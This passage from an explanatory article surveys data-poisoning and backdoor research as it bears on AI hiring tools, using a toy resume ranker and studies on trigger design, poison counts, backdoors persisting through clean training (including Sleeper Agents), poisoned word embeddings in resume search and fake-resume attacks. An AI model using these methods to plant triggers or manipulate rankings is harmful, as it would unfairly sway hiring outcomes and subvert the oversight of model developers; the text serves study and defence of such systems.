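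Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, studied an attacker who can choose which labelled files to poison. They trained a substitute model on the same data and used it to find texts whose true label it gave a low probability. Putting the trigger in the texts with the lowest probabilities generally worked best, and clean accuracy fell little or not at all. This corresponds to moving up the table towards lower merit. The chosen texts also worked well against other models, especially when the substitute and the victim were both transformers, the type of network behind current language models. An insider could do something similar by adding the certificate to the files of people whom recruiters had interviewed against expectations. Every label would still match what happened, so checking the labels would reveal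 nothing wrong.

An attacker who can't see the training data may still be able to build a substitute. Cinà and colleagues describe earlier work in which attackers collect similar data, train their own model and design poisoned examples against it, which then also work on the victim's model. The Corvane backdoor doesn't need this, since any weak resume with the right label will do. Substitutes matter more for targeted poisoning without a trigger, where the attacker has to influence how the model treats one particular person. Goldblum and colleagues give the formula for one such method, the feature collision, which looks for the example x that minimises

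‖f(x) − f(x_target)‖² + β‖x − x_base‖²

Here f turns an input into an embedding, x_target is the input whose treatment the attacker wants to change, x_base is an ordinary, correctly labelled example, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term brings the example's embedding close to the target's. The second keeps the example looking like x_base, so its label still seems right. In Mara's case, the result would be a resume that reads like one of the company's normal successful applications but has almost the same embedding as hers. Most of this work used images. The method is harder to apply to text, because a word can't change by a tiny amount the way a pixel can.

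Cinà and colleagues point out that feature collisions also fail if the victim keeps training the part of the model that produces the embeddings, because the target and the poisoned example then move apart. Goldblum and colleagues also cover a more general approach, in which the attacker chooses poisoned examples so that the model gives the desired answer for the target after the victim has trained on them. This involves two nested problems, and the inner one is the victim's own training. In the toy example, the inner problem is a single equation for w, but for a neural network the attacker has to simulate the training over and over, which takes a lot of computing.

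### Words, grammar, style and universities as triggers

A trigger doesn't have to be a name or a phrase. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) compared several kinds of trigger on short film reviews, with a poisoning rate of 1%. The attacks were clean-label and meant to make negative reviews pass as positive.

| Trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| A meaningless token, "cf" | 7% |
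| A fixed phrase about watching a 3D film | 19% |
| A fixed grammatical pattern | 27% |
| Biblical style, written by a specialised style-transfer model | 19% |
| Biblical style, written by GPT-3.5 | 92% |
| Tweet style, written by GPT-3.5 | 26% |

The rare token probably did worst here, despite working well in the toy, because the labels were correct. When "cf" is added to a plainly positive review, the model can predict the label without learning anything about "cf". A biblical rewrite changes every sentence, which probably hides some of the usual signs of a positive review and makes the style the easiest thing to learn from. The poor result for tweets fits You and colleagues' explanation that a trigger style has to differ enough from the clean training data, since online film reviews already sound a bit like tweets.

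A grammatical pattern is a less conspicuous trigger than biblical English, which few applicants would use in a resume. Kirci and Gursoy give an example in which each sentence opens with a subordinate clause, followed by a comma and the main clause. But resumes consist largely of fragments and lists, so there may be few full sentences to rewrite. The house style of a popular chatbot would look natural, but too many honest applicants now write that way, which is the same problem as with "Excel". Kirci and Gursoy also tested BITE, an earlier method that spreads the trigger over several ordinary words, each of which becomes slightly more common in texts with the target label. With their selection method, simpler triggers matched or beat BITE in many configurations.

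The trigger can also be an attribute that some honest applicants already have, such as a degree from a particular university. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that, without strong assumptions about the data, nothing distinguishes a backdoor trigger from a naturally occurring feature. Its example is a tennis ball, which acts as a natural trigger in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Someone who knew about the association could exploit it.

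Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 honest applicants attended a small university, that their merit is −2, and that the usual 12% of them got interviews. If 50 poisoned resumes also list that university, w settles at about 2.88, and a weak graduate's chance of an interview rises to 71%. Twenty honest resumes are too few to prevent this. An accuracy test would reveal little, since even 20 changed predictions would shift accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Graduates of that university benefit without adding anything to their resumes and may never learn why. Here backdoors overlap with targeted poisoning without a trigger, because the planted behaviour depends on an attribute that nobody has to insert.

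### What the toy leaves out

In a real network the merit part isn't fixed, and no single weight belongs to the certificate. The network has many weights, written together as θ, and one training run sets them all. Flynn and colleagues write the objective in a form that applies well beyond the toy:

minimise (1 − φ) × (average loss on clean data) + φ × (average loss on poisoned data) + penalty on θ

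where φ is the poisoning rate. The toy is a special case in which the clean part doesn't depend on w. In general the two parts share weights, and the attack succeeds quietly if some setting of θ makes both losses small. Whether the count or the share of poisoned examples decides the outcome depends partly on how the penalty scales with the data.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, call this "learning two classifiers in one". They show that a model's memorisation capacity determines whether a backdoor is possible. This capacity is roughly the number of separate sets of unusual inputs the model could label arbitrarily without changing its answers on ordinary data. A linear model has such capacity when clean data leave some features unused, as with the certificate. With enough unused dimensions, even a random direction works as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't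 need to know the data.

Manoj and Blum also found cases in which the attack leaves evidence. Suppose a clear gap separates the two classes, the trigger moves an input by no more than the width of that gap, and a limit on the weights stops the model from drawing too sharp a boundary. Then no weights within the limit can fit all the clean and poisoned labels, and the remaining training error shows that something is wrong. Hiring records are too inconsistent to have such a gap, so a model trained on them will have some training error even without poisoning.

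Larger networks generally have more spare capacity, but they behave less predictably than the toy. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020), Truong, Jones and colleagues varied the network design, the trigger and the form of regularisation. The attack success rate differed widely between combinations and exceeded 60% for several, while the choice of trigger had very little effect on accuracy. A stricter penalty always weakens the backdoor in the toy. Regularisation usually weakened it in their experiments too, but some forms made no difference or slightly raised the success rate.

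The toy's trigger is also either present or absent, while a network may respond to something that only resembles its trigger. Chen and colleagues illustrate a fairly exact backdoor in face recognition, which responds to one pair of reading glasses but not to a different pair. Text triggers can be less exact. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (2023) used the phrase "I love diffusion" as a trigger and found that prompts with only some of those words also set it off. The fix was to change the training process, which an attacker who only supplies data can't do. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* tested its backdoor on paraphrases and on trigger words that the model hadn't seen, and success was generally higher with the unseen words. The toy's trigger combines the made-up word "Corvane" with the ordinary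 words "certificate", "flow" and "planning", so an applicant with a genuine qualification in flow planning might get some of the same lift by accident.

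## How many poisoned examples are needed, and does the effect last?

In the toy ranker, 50 poisoned resumes raised a weak candidate's chance of an interview from 12% to 91%. They would have had the same effect among 10 million resumes, because no honest resume named the Corvane certificate. If real models work this way, an attacker needs the same number of poisoned examples however much data a company has. More data would make the company safer if clean examples diluted the poison, because the attacker would then have to poison a certain share of the data.

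### Number and share in the toy ranker

The toy's result depends on how the penalty works. The toy adds up the losses on all the resumes and then adds a penalty of fixed strength. Some training software averages the losses instead:

minimise (1/N) × (sum of the losses) + (κ/2)w²

where N is the number of resumes and κ sets the strength of the penalty. Multiplying this by N doesn't change which w is best, and it gives the earlier formula with λ = κN. So the penalty gets stricter, relative to any one resume, as the file grows. With κ = 0.0001, 50 poisoned resumes have these effects:

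| Resumes in the file | λ | Weak candidate's chance with the certificate | Poisoned resumes needed for a 91% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 91% | 50 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 55% | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 17% | 5,000 |

Here the share decides the outcome, and 0.5% is enough at every size.

The share of poisoned examples also matters when honest resumes contain the trigger, as with "Excel". If 1,000 honest resumes mention Excel, fifty poisoned ones raise a weak candidate's chance to 16%. If the file grows tenfold, so that 10,000 honest resumes mention Excel, the same fifty leave that chance close to 12%.

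A neural network doesn't exactly match either version. Training usually stops after a set number of passes through the data, so each poisoned example is used to update the weights the same number of times, however many clean examples there are. But the clean examples also change weights that the backdoor depends on, and may partly undo it. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger.

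### Experiments that varied the number

An early result came from instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as written instructions. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried to make language models treat any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. They added 100 poisoned examples to a training set of roughly 5,000 and tested the models on 13 tasks outside the training data. A model with 3 billion parameters (weights) labelled 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned James Bond as positive. When the poisoned examples were correctly labelled, the rate was 55.6% with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400. Longer training greatly strengthened the effect, from 21.4% after two passes through the data to 92.8% after ten. But Wan and colleagues didn't vary the amount of clean data, so we can't tell from their results whether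 the model needed 100 examples or 2% of the total.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the training data. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text, as developers normally do. The poisoned examples were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. The team counted an attack as successful if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose by more than 50.

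Poisoning with 250 documents worked at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Poisoning with 100 documents never worked. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different behaviour, switching from English to German. They resumed training an existing model with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended on how many poisoned texts the model had seen. But the attack needed more poisoned texts when they made up a large part of a batch, the set of examples a model processes before each update to its weights. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, so several poisoned texts in one update are partly wasted.

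Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the logistics company's situation. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 questions and answers, some of which had the trigger and a German answer. At all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% with somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. A formula fitted to these results was

attack success rate ≈ (2/N)^(0.9^n)

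where n is the number of poisoned examples and N is the total. As n rises, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%. By this formula, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the number needed for 80% success by only about 17%. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit the same data, and the rounded coefficients make this one a poor guide to exact numbers.

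Other settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. In tests on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through the training data and were mostly ineffective when they all came at the start.

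### What the 92.7% figure counts

The number of poisoned examples looks much larger in the experiment on command-running agents by Zhang and co-authors at UC Berkeley, the University of Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, or about 500,000 documents in a set of 100 billion tokens. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the pretraining was followed by three rounds of clean training. The planted command would download and run an attacker's script. In the most successful version, the trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which a user's own request might include.

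The headline result for the largest model was that, for 92.7% of about 1,000 requests containing the trigger, the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 answers. Across single answers, the rate was 50.9%. The researchers argue that the more generous measure is appropriate because a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

The two rates together show that the backdoor worked better on some requests than on others. If every request had a 50.9% chance of setting it off, 32 attempts would almost never all fail, yet they did for about 7% of requests. The difference is larger for the other trigger, a rare string of symbols, which worked in 1.8% of single answers. If that chance were the same for every request, about 44% of requests would have at least one success in 32 attempts (1 − 0.982³² ≈ 0.44). The actual figure was 10.5%, so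 most of the successes came from a small number of requests.

For a ranker, the single-answer rate is usually the relevant one, because the ranker scores Mara's application once and many rankers would give the same score if she sent it again. The certificate's seller is more like the agent's attacker, because the product can fail for some customers as long as it works for enough of them to keep selling.

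The agent attack weakened sharply with fewer poisoned documents. In the largest model, 2,500 documents containing the rare string gave a success rate of 1.4% when the attack was allowed 32 attempts and 0.07% for single answers. With 250 documents, the number that worked in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, Zhang found no successes in five tests across the three model sizes and both triggers. Each test was a single training run.

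The results don't contradict each other, because the studies planted different behaviours and measured them at different points.

| Study | Planted behaviour | When measured | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Treat text with the trigger as positive | Straight after the poisoned fine-tuning | 100 of about 5,000 | 92.8% of test texts |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Produce gibberish | At the end of pretraining | 250, at every size | Perplexity up by more than 200 |
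| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Answer in German | Straight after the poisoned fine-tuning | 50 to 90 of 1,000 to 100,000 | Over 80% of answers |
| Zhang | Write one particular command | After three more rounds of clean training | About 500,000 | 92.7% over 32 attempts, 50.9% for single answers |

Backdoors that make a model output gibberish or German are probably easy to plant. Any model can produce random tokens, and GPT-3.5 already knew German, so it only had to learn when to use it. A resume ranker's backdoor is similarly easy, because the ranker already gives some resumes high scores and only has to learn one more reason to do so. Planting an exact command that survives three more rounds of training is harder, so it isn't surprising that it took more documents. 250 documents is therefore not a universal threshold.

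Some of Zhang's results also fit poorly with the idea that only the number of poisoned documents matters. Fifty thousand of them gave 20.8% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but 0.8% in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. The larger model gave higher percentages than the smaller one at equal poisoning rates and on equal amounts of text, so the extra clean text may have diluted the poison. The 20.8% and 0.8% figures each come from one run, so chance could also explain the difference. In the main experiment, three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger ranged from 24% to 84%.

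### When the share matters

General sabotage depends on the share of poisoned data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether someone had corrupted part of the pretraining text, then compared their perplexity on clean text. The damage grew as a power of the poisoning rate:

damage ≈ C × (poisoning rate)^a

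The values of C and a depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. Halder and colleagues also proved that in a simple, smooth model the exponent a would normally be 2, so doubling the poisoning rate would quadruple the damage. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, which they attribute to rare but informative examples in language data. The difference from backdoors makes sense because corrupted text and clean text push the model toward different predictions in the same contexts, while little clean text contains a backdoor's rare trigger.

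Targeted poisoning without a trigger may also depend on the share of the training data that is poisoned. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models prefer one company to a competitor, such as Boeing to Airbus. They added short passages praising the favoured company, which made up 0.001% to 0.1% of the training tokens. They checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring that company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Before any fine-tuning, the shift towards the favoured company was roughly the same across models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, especially at the higher poisoning rates.

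The largest of these models trained on 20 times as much text as the smallest, so at a fixed rate it also saw 20 times as many poisoned tokens. If only the number of poisoned tokens mattered, the largest model should have shifted more, unless the smaller models were already close to the maximum. There is plenty of clean text about Boeing and Airbus, and it can counteract the poisoned text, much as honest resumes that mention Excel can. There is no honest text about the Corvane certificate, so there would be less to counteract the seller's marketing pages.

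An outsider would have to try to plant many more poisoned documents than end up in the training data. Graf and colleagues simulated posting comments on web pages and estimated that an attempted comment on a random page would end up in a pretraining set 0.13% of the time. Most pages don't take comments, and filters remove many of those that do. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into the data would take attempts on about 190,000 pages.

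### Are larger models easier to poison?

Larger models are often easier to poison, but the studies disagree. In Wan and colleagues' main experiment, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the planted errors as the 770-million-parameter model. The trend reversed when the aim was to ruin the model's output on tasks of every kind. The trigger then lowered the smallest model's score by 36.9 points and the largest model's by 25.0.

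Zhang found that the attack succeeded much more often in larger models. All three models read the same amount of text with the same number of poisoned documents, but the success rate over 32 attempts with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. The researchers suggest that larger models retain a rare association better through later training. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for company preferences. After clean instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the planted shift in preference, while a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

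The studies may disagree because they tested different types of behaviour. If a trigger never appears in later training, nothing in that training corrects the model's response to it, and a larger model has more room to store that response. A general preference between two companies affects ordinary text, where a larger model may adapt more thoroughly to its new training. This explanation is speculative, and the studies also used different model sizes and measures. An employer shouldn't assume that a small model is safe or that a larger one is more dangerous.

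### Does later clean training remove the behaviour?

In the toy model, suppose the company keeps training the poisoned ranker on honest resumes only. None of them name the certificate, so only the penalty changes w, shrinking it a little at every step. By the time w has halved, a weak candidate with the certificate has a 54% chance of an interview, down from 91%. Without the penalty, w stays at 4.35. In a real network, clean training also changes weights that the backdoor shares with other behaviour, which can weaken the backdoor or leave it intact.

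The best-known evidence that backdoors can last is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, Hubinger's team fine-tuned backdoors into a model in Anthropic's Claude family, and the backdoors survived standard safety training. They lasted better in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour worked best against the backdoors, especially in smaller models. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) cites this work as evidence that nobody yet knows how to remove such backdoors effectively. Newer experiments suggest this is too pessimistic for some backdoors and about right for others.

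Several of Souly and colleagues' backdoors weakened with further training. When the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. The German-switching backdoor planted during pretraining weakened slowly over at least 1,700 further steps, and the speed varied with how the poisoned texts had been mixed in. Examples that contradicted the behaviour weakened backdoors much faster. After GPT-3.5 was trained on at least 100 German questions with English answers, its backdoor worked less than 30% of the time, even though those examples didn't need to contain the trigger.

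Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, compared an ordinary backdoor with one whose trigger the attacker designed to survive later training. They planted both in language models that judged whether film reviews were positive, then fine-tuned the models on clean reviews.

| Model | Ordinary trigger, before and after | Trigger designed to last, before and after |
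|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100%, 70% | 100%, 100% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 87%, 4% | 100%, 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 46%, 0% | 100%, 100% |

The durable trigger still worked at least 99% of the time after more training on mathematics and programming. The users mixed some clean film reviews into that training so that the model wouldn't forget its original task, but this also helped preserve the backdoor. When Cui and colleagues left the reviews out of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's training, the trigger's success rate fell to 67%, but accuracy on ordinary reviews also fell, from 88% to 81%. To design a trigger like this, the attacker needs a copy of the model and has to do the poisoned training, so it could be a vendor or someone who publishes a model for download, but not an applicant.

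Other recent results suggest that the effect tends to last. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned models that write out their reasoning, and further fine-tuning on clean data lowered the attack's success rate only from 81% to 80%. For another poisoned model, two passes of preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse answers) lowered the success rate from 60% to 51%, while the model's score on a mathematics test fell from 64% to 51%. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors that were hidden in task instructions and stayed highly active after further fine-tuning on other datasets.

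Later training can even make a backdoor appear. In Zhang's largest model, the success rate over 32 attempts with the file-path trigger was 30% at the end of pretraining, with results from 1% to 85% across three runs. It rose to 92% after the first round of clean fine-tuning and stayed there through the next two. The rate rose because the model had learned the association in pretraining, but learned the format in which agents receive requests and reply only during clean fine-tuning. A test of the pretrained model alone could have missed the backdoor.

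### Fine-tuning on 10,000 applications

The closest match to the logistics company's case is Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, where 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough. That would be 0.5% to 0.9% of the company's file. The match is loose because a ranker learns from noisier labels than a model learning to answer in German, and the learning rate alone can change the number severalfold. Simpler models don't look safer. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusager (2026) put a visible mark on 400 of 8,000 training images, and the mark then triggered the planted behavior in three standard classifiers 97% to 100% of the time. They didn't test smaller numbers, so the minimum could be much lower.

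An insider who adds the certificate to 50 files and marks them all "interviewed" would be at the bottom of the 50-to-90 range. The certificate's seller would be well short of it after one year of honest labelling, because only 8 of the 40 customers who applied got the label the seller wanted. The other 32 files weaken the link between the certificate and an interview, unless other features account for their labels. Mara's own application provides only one example.

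Collecting more applications would help less than the company might expect. If it grows its dataset from 10,000 applications to 100,000, the experiments suggest that the number of poisoned examples needed would barely change, while outsiders would have had ten times as many chances to supply them. A rule that no single source may provide more than 0.5% of the data would allow 50 applications from each source at the old size and 500 at the new one. The toy model is a partial exception, because a penalty that grows with the dataset does dilute the poison, but someone would have to check how the training software sets that penalty.

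How long the effect lasts depends on how the company updates the ranker. If it trains a new model each year on all its records, each model learns from the poisoned files again and the backdoor returns at close to full strength. If it continues training last year's model on new, clean applications, an ordinary backdoor may well fade, though the results above range from almost no change to complete removal. If it starts again from the original language model and trains only on new records, anything planted through the old applications is gone.

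None of these updates would reliably remove a backdoor that was already in the language model when the company obtained it. The agents in Zhang's study kept their backdoors after five passes of training on more than 140,000 clean examples. In the earlier experiment with nine trigger words, most of the words still worked after fine-tuning on 8,000 clean texts, close to the size of the company's file. Such a backdoor would affect a resume's score only if it carried over from producing text to ranking people.

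## What happened when researchers poisoned resume search and job matching?

Researchers have twice poisoned the data behind a hiring tool and measured the effect on real resumes or career histories. In 2020, one team moved chosen resumes to the top of a search engine's results by altering a copy of Wikipedia. In 2024, another team mixed invented career histories with real ones and changed which employers a model recommended. Both teams attacked types of model that are now old, and neither attacked a live system.

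### How word embeddings come from counts

A recruiter who searches for "logistics" will miss a good resume that only mentions "warehousing", unless the search engine has a record that the two words are related. Older engines often got this record from word embeddings, which give every word one fixed list of numbers. Software learns these numbers by counting how often each pair of words appears close together in a large body of text, such as Wikipedia. In GloVe, a popular method from 2014, two words that are d places apart add 1/d to the count for that pair, so closer words count more.

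The table gives invented counts for a few words, along with the cosine similarity between each word's row and the "logistics" row.

| Word | Near "stock" | Near "pallet" | Near "forecast" | Near "violin" | Similarity to "logistics" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| logistics | 40 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 1.00 |
| warehousing | 20 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0.89 |
| orchestra | 1 | 0 | 2 | 50 | 0.03 |
| Corvane, after some planted text | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |

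"Corvane" is now closer to "logistics" than "warehousing" is, although its counts add up to only 9, because cosine similarity compares the proportions in each row and ignores the totals. The attacker would need far more text to move "orchestra", which already has counts from unpoisoned text that place it near other words. An invented word has no such counts, which is also why the Corvane certificate worked so well as a trigger in the toy ranker.

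Real methods don't compare the raw rows, which can have hundreds of thousands of columns. GloVe compresses each row to about 100 numbers. For each word u it finds two short vectors, w_u and c_u, and a number b_u that allows for how common the word is, so that for every pair of words

w_u · c_v + b_u + b_v ≈ log(count for u and v)

The embedding of u is w_u + c_u. Multiplying two embeddings gives

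(w_u + c_u) · (w_v + c_v) = (w_u · c_v + c_u · w_v) + (w_u · w_v + c_u · c_v)

The terms that mix w with c are large when two words often appear together. The terms that pair w with w and c with c seem to be large when two words appear among the same other words, even if they rarely appear together. *Humpty Dumpty* (Schuster, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a GloVe model trained on Wikipedia, where "terrible" is one of the three words closest to "horrible" but ranks 3,675th on a measure of how strongly words occur together. An attacker can use both kinds of closeness by putting the invented word next to the target word and among the words that usually surround the target.

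### How query expansion uses them

Query expansion adds related words to a search before the engine runs it:

1. The recruiter types "iOS".
2. The engine looks up the K words whose embeddings are closest to that of "iOS". With K = 1, it might find "Android".
3. It searches for both words and scores each resume by the words it shares with the longer query.
4. It sorts the resumes by score.

The scoring formula gives rare words more weight, because a word that appears in every resume doesn't help to choose between them. A common formula for the weight is log(N/n), where N is the number of resumes and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 2,000 resumes, a word that appears in 200 has a weight of 2.3, and a word that appears in only one has a weight of 7.6. If an attacker can get an invented word into the expanded query, the one resume that contains it gets the largest possible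 weight for a matching word.

### The resume-search experiment

Schuster and colleagues collected about 2,000 resumes, along with job descriptions, from a mailing list for cybersecurity professionals. They used about 700 job titles containing "junior", "senior" or "lead" as search queries. They picked 18 terms that appeared often in those titles, such as "iOS", "devops", "Python" and "analyst", and left out very common words such as "software". For each term, they copied 20 resumes that contained it, added a different made-up string to each copy, and put the copies into the collection. In practice, such a string could pass for a social media handle.

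The researchers first calculated which counts would make an invented word the nearest neighbour of the target term. They then used a program to turn the counts into sequences of up to 11 words, added these to a copy of Wikipedia downloaded in January 2018, and retrained the embeddings on it.

| Embedding method | Sequences added, average for successful cases | Terms whose nearest neighbour became the made-up word |
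|---|---|---|
| GloVe, smaller attack | 211 | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| GloVe, larger attack | 661 | 17 of 18 (94%) |
| SGNS | 215 | 7 of 18 (39%) |

SGNS, another method from the same period, belongs to the word2vec family. Its 39% is not directly comparable with GloVe's 94%, because the larger GloVe attack used three times as much text. With about 210 sequences each, the difference was 11 terms for GloVe against 7 for SGNS, which is weak evidence that SGNS is safer. Even the larger attack added at most about 7,300 words to Wikipedia's roughly two billion.

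When the made-up word did become a neighbour, the resume carrying it rose sharply. These are median positions before and after the attack:

| Neighbours added for each query word (K) | Search for the term alone | Search for a full job title |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 → 1 | 103 → 6 |
| 3 | 103 → 5 | 108 → 10 |
| 5 | 107 → 10 | 111 → 14 |

The effect is smaller for longer queries, probably because the made-up word is then only one of many words that can earn a resume points. The positions leave out attempts in which the made-up word never became a neighbour, so an attacker couldn't count on reaching them. All the test resumes already contained the search term. The experiment therefore shows how a candidate who lists iOS could overtake about 87 others who might fit equally well, but not how far someone with no iOS experience would rise.

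Schuster and colleagues compared poisoning the embeddings with a simpler trick, a form of the keyword stuffing that Samadi and colleagues studied. An applicant who guesses that the engine will add "Android" to a search for "iOS" can put "Android" in the resume. The poisoned embeddings gave positions about 2.5 times better on average, and the applicant didn't have to claim experience with Android.

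In a separate test on 100 pairs of ordinary words, an attacker with a random tenth of Wikipedia's articles did about as well as one with the whole text. In both cases, the median source word rose from a position near 190,000 to become the target's second-closest neighbour. Guessing the embedding method correctly mattered more. An attack planned with GloVe but used on SGNS reached a median position of only 152, and one planned with SGNS but used on GloVe reached 110.

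The made-up string is a trigger, like the Corvane line. The attack changed only the embeddings, which served as a kind of thesaurus, and not the scoring formula. The formula would still limit the certificate's seller, because the reward for a rare word falls as more resumes contain it. In a collection of 2,000 resumes, log(N/n) drops from 7.6 with one customer to 3.9 with 40.

The weakest part of the attack is getting the text into Wikipedia. Schuster and colleagues never edited the live site, where an editor would probably notice hundreds of ungrammatical word sequences. They did find ways to make the text look more natural to an automatic filter.

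### Does this still apply to newer search engines?

The exact attack depends on a fixed embedding for every word and a search engine that looks up each word's neighbours. Large platforms no longer search this way. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's current system for finding jobs and people, in which a language model turns the query and each job or profile into an embedding of the whole text, and a smaller language model re-orders the best 250 results. Language models usually break an unfamiliar word into pieces they have seen before, so a made-up string has no embedding of its own for an attacker to move. But a small employer might well still search its resumes with something close to the 2020 set-up.

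Search that compares embeddings of whole texts can also be poisoned. In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor, triggered by grammar errors, in a model that finds Wikipedia passages to answer questions. They took 20% of the training pairs and added errors to both the question and its correct passage, so every label stayed correct. Training moved the embeddings of each pair closer together, and the model learned to match ungrammatical questions with ungrammatical passages whatever their subject. They then added errors to 10,000 of the 21 million passages the model searched and counted how often at least one of these appeared in the top five results.

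| Question set | Clean questions | Questions with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| WebQuestions | 0.3% | 12.5% |
| TREC | 0.4% | 8.8% |
| TriviaQA | 0.8% | 41.9% |
| SQuAD | 1.5% | 52.2% |

On clean questions, the backdoored model's accuracy was within about one percentage point of the clean model's.

The attack's success depended heavily on which wrong passages were used to train the search model. These can be the right answers to other questions in the same batch, or "hard negatives", passages chosen because they look relevant but aren't. On WebQuestions, the attack worked 3.5% of the time with wrong passages from the batch alone and 59.9% with hard negatives alone. Some of the passages from the batch are poisoned too, so training pushes ungrammatical questions away from them. Hard negatives are mostly clean, so training on them doesn't weaken the link between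 ungrammatical questions and poisoned passages. This matters for hiring because Yu and colleagues also used hard negatives to improve their resume matcher, though they chose them in a different way.

In a similar attack on hiring, the job post would correspond to the question and the resume to the passage. An applicant can put errors in a resume but not in the employer's job post, so the trigger would have to be something that many posts already contain. The amount of poisoned data needed is a bigger obstacle. At the logistics company, a 20% poisoning rate would mean 2,000 of the 10,000 records, more than any outsider or careful insider could manage. The attack was generally less successful at lower rates, and 5% was the lowest that Long and colleagues tried.

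Other researchers have since planted backdoors in models that search computer code. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025), the main attack placed only ten harmful snippets in the collection being searched, less than 0.05% of it. This figure can mislead because it counts documents in the collection, not training examples. In hiring, the equivalent would be a few poisoned resumes among thousands of applications, and submitting them would be easier than planting the backdoor.

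### The fake-resume experiment

Job platforms are exposed to fake accounts, and Yamashita, Tran and Lee (2024) point out in *Fake Resume Attacks* that few platforms check the work histories people enter. In 2022, LinkedIn turned out to have 1,000 fake profiles of Chinese SpaceX engineers.

Yamashita and colleagues attacked career-prediction models, which take the list of companies a person has worked for and predict the next one. A platform can use the predictions to recommend ten companies to each job seeker, or to give a company a shortlist of people. The researchers had three main goals:

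- **Company promotion:** get a chosen company onto more job seekers' lists.
- **Company demotion:** take a rival off those lists.
- **User promotion:** get chosen people onto the shortlists of large companies.

All three are targeted poisoning without a trigger and belong to an older family of attacks on recommendation systems. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025), researchers have manipulated YouTube, Amazon and Yelp in experiments, and Amazon, Sony and eBay have reported real attacks.

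FRANCIS, the system that writes the fake resumes, has three parts. A generator builds a career one employer at a time, based on the employers so far and some random numbers. A realism rule limits its choices, using a network in which two companies are linked if someone in the data moved from one to the other. In the main experiments, each employer had to be reachable from the others in the career within three links. The last part is a substitute for the platform's model, a small network trained to do the same prediction task. For company promotion, the generator learns to minimise

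−(1/N) × (sum over N people and all target companies of P_ij)

where P_ij is the substitute's probability that person i will go to company j next. Removing the minus sign turns this into demotion. The researchers then added the finished resumes to the training data of three published models, including NEMO, which LinkedIn researchers described in 2017. FRANCIS worked against all three, and the figures below are for NEMO.

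The realism rule excludes the most absurd careers, but it is looser than it sounds. The average technology company in the network has about 9 links and the average large one has 43, so three links can connect employers that no real person has ever moved between.

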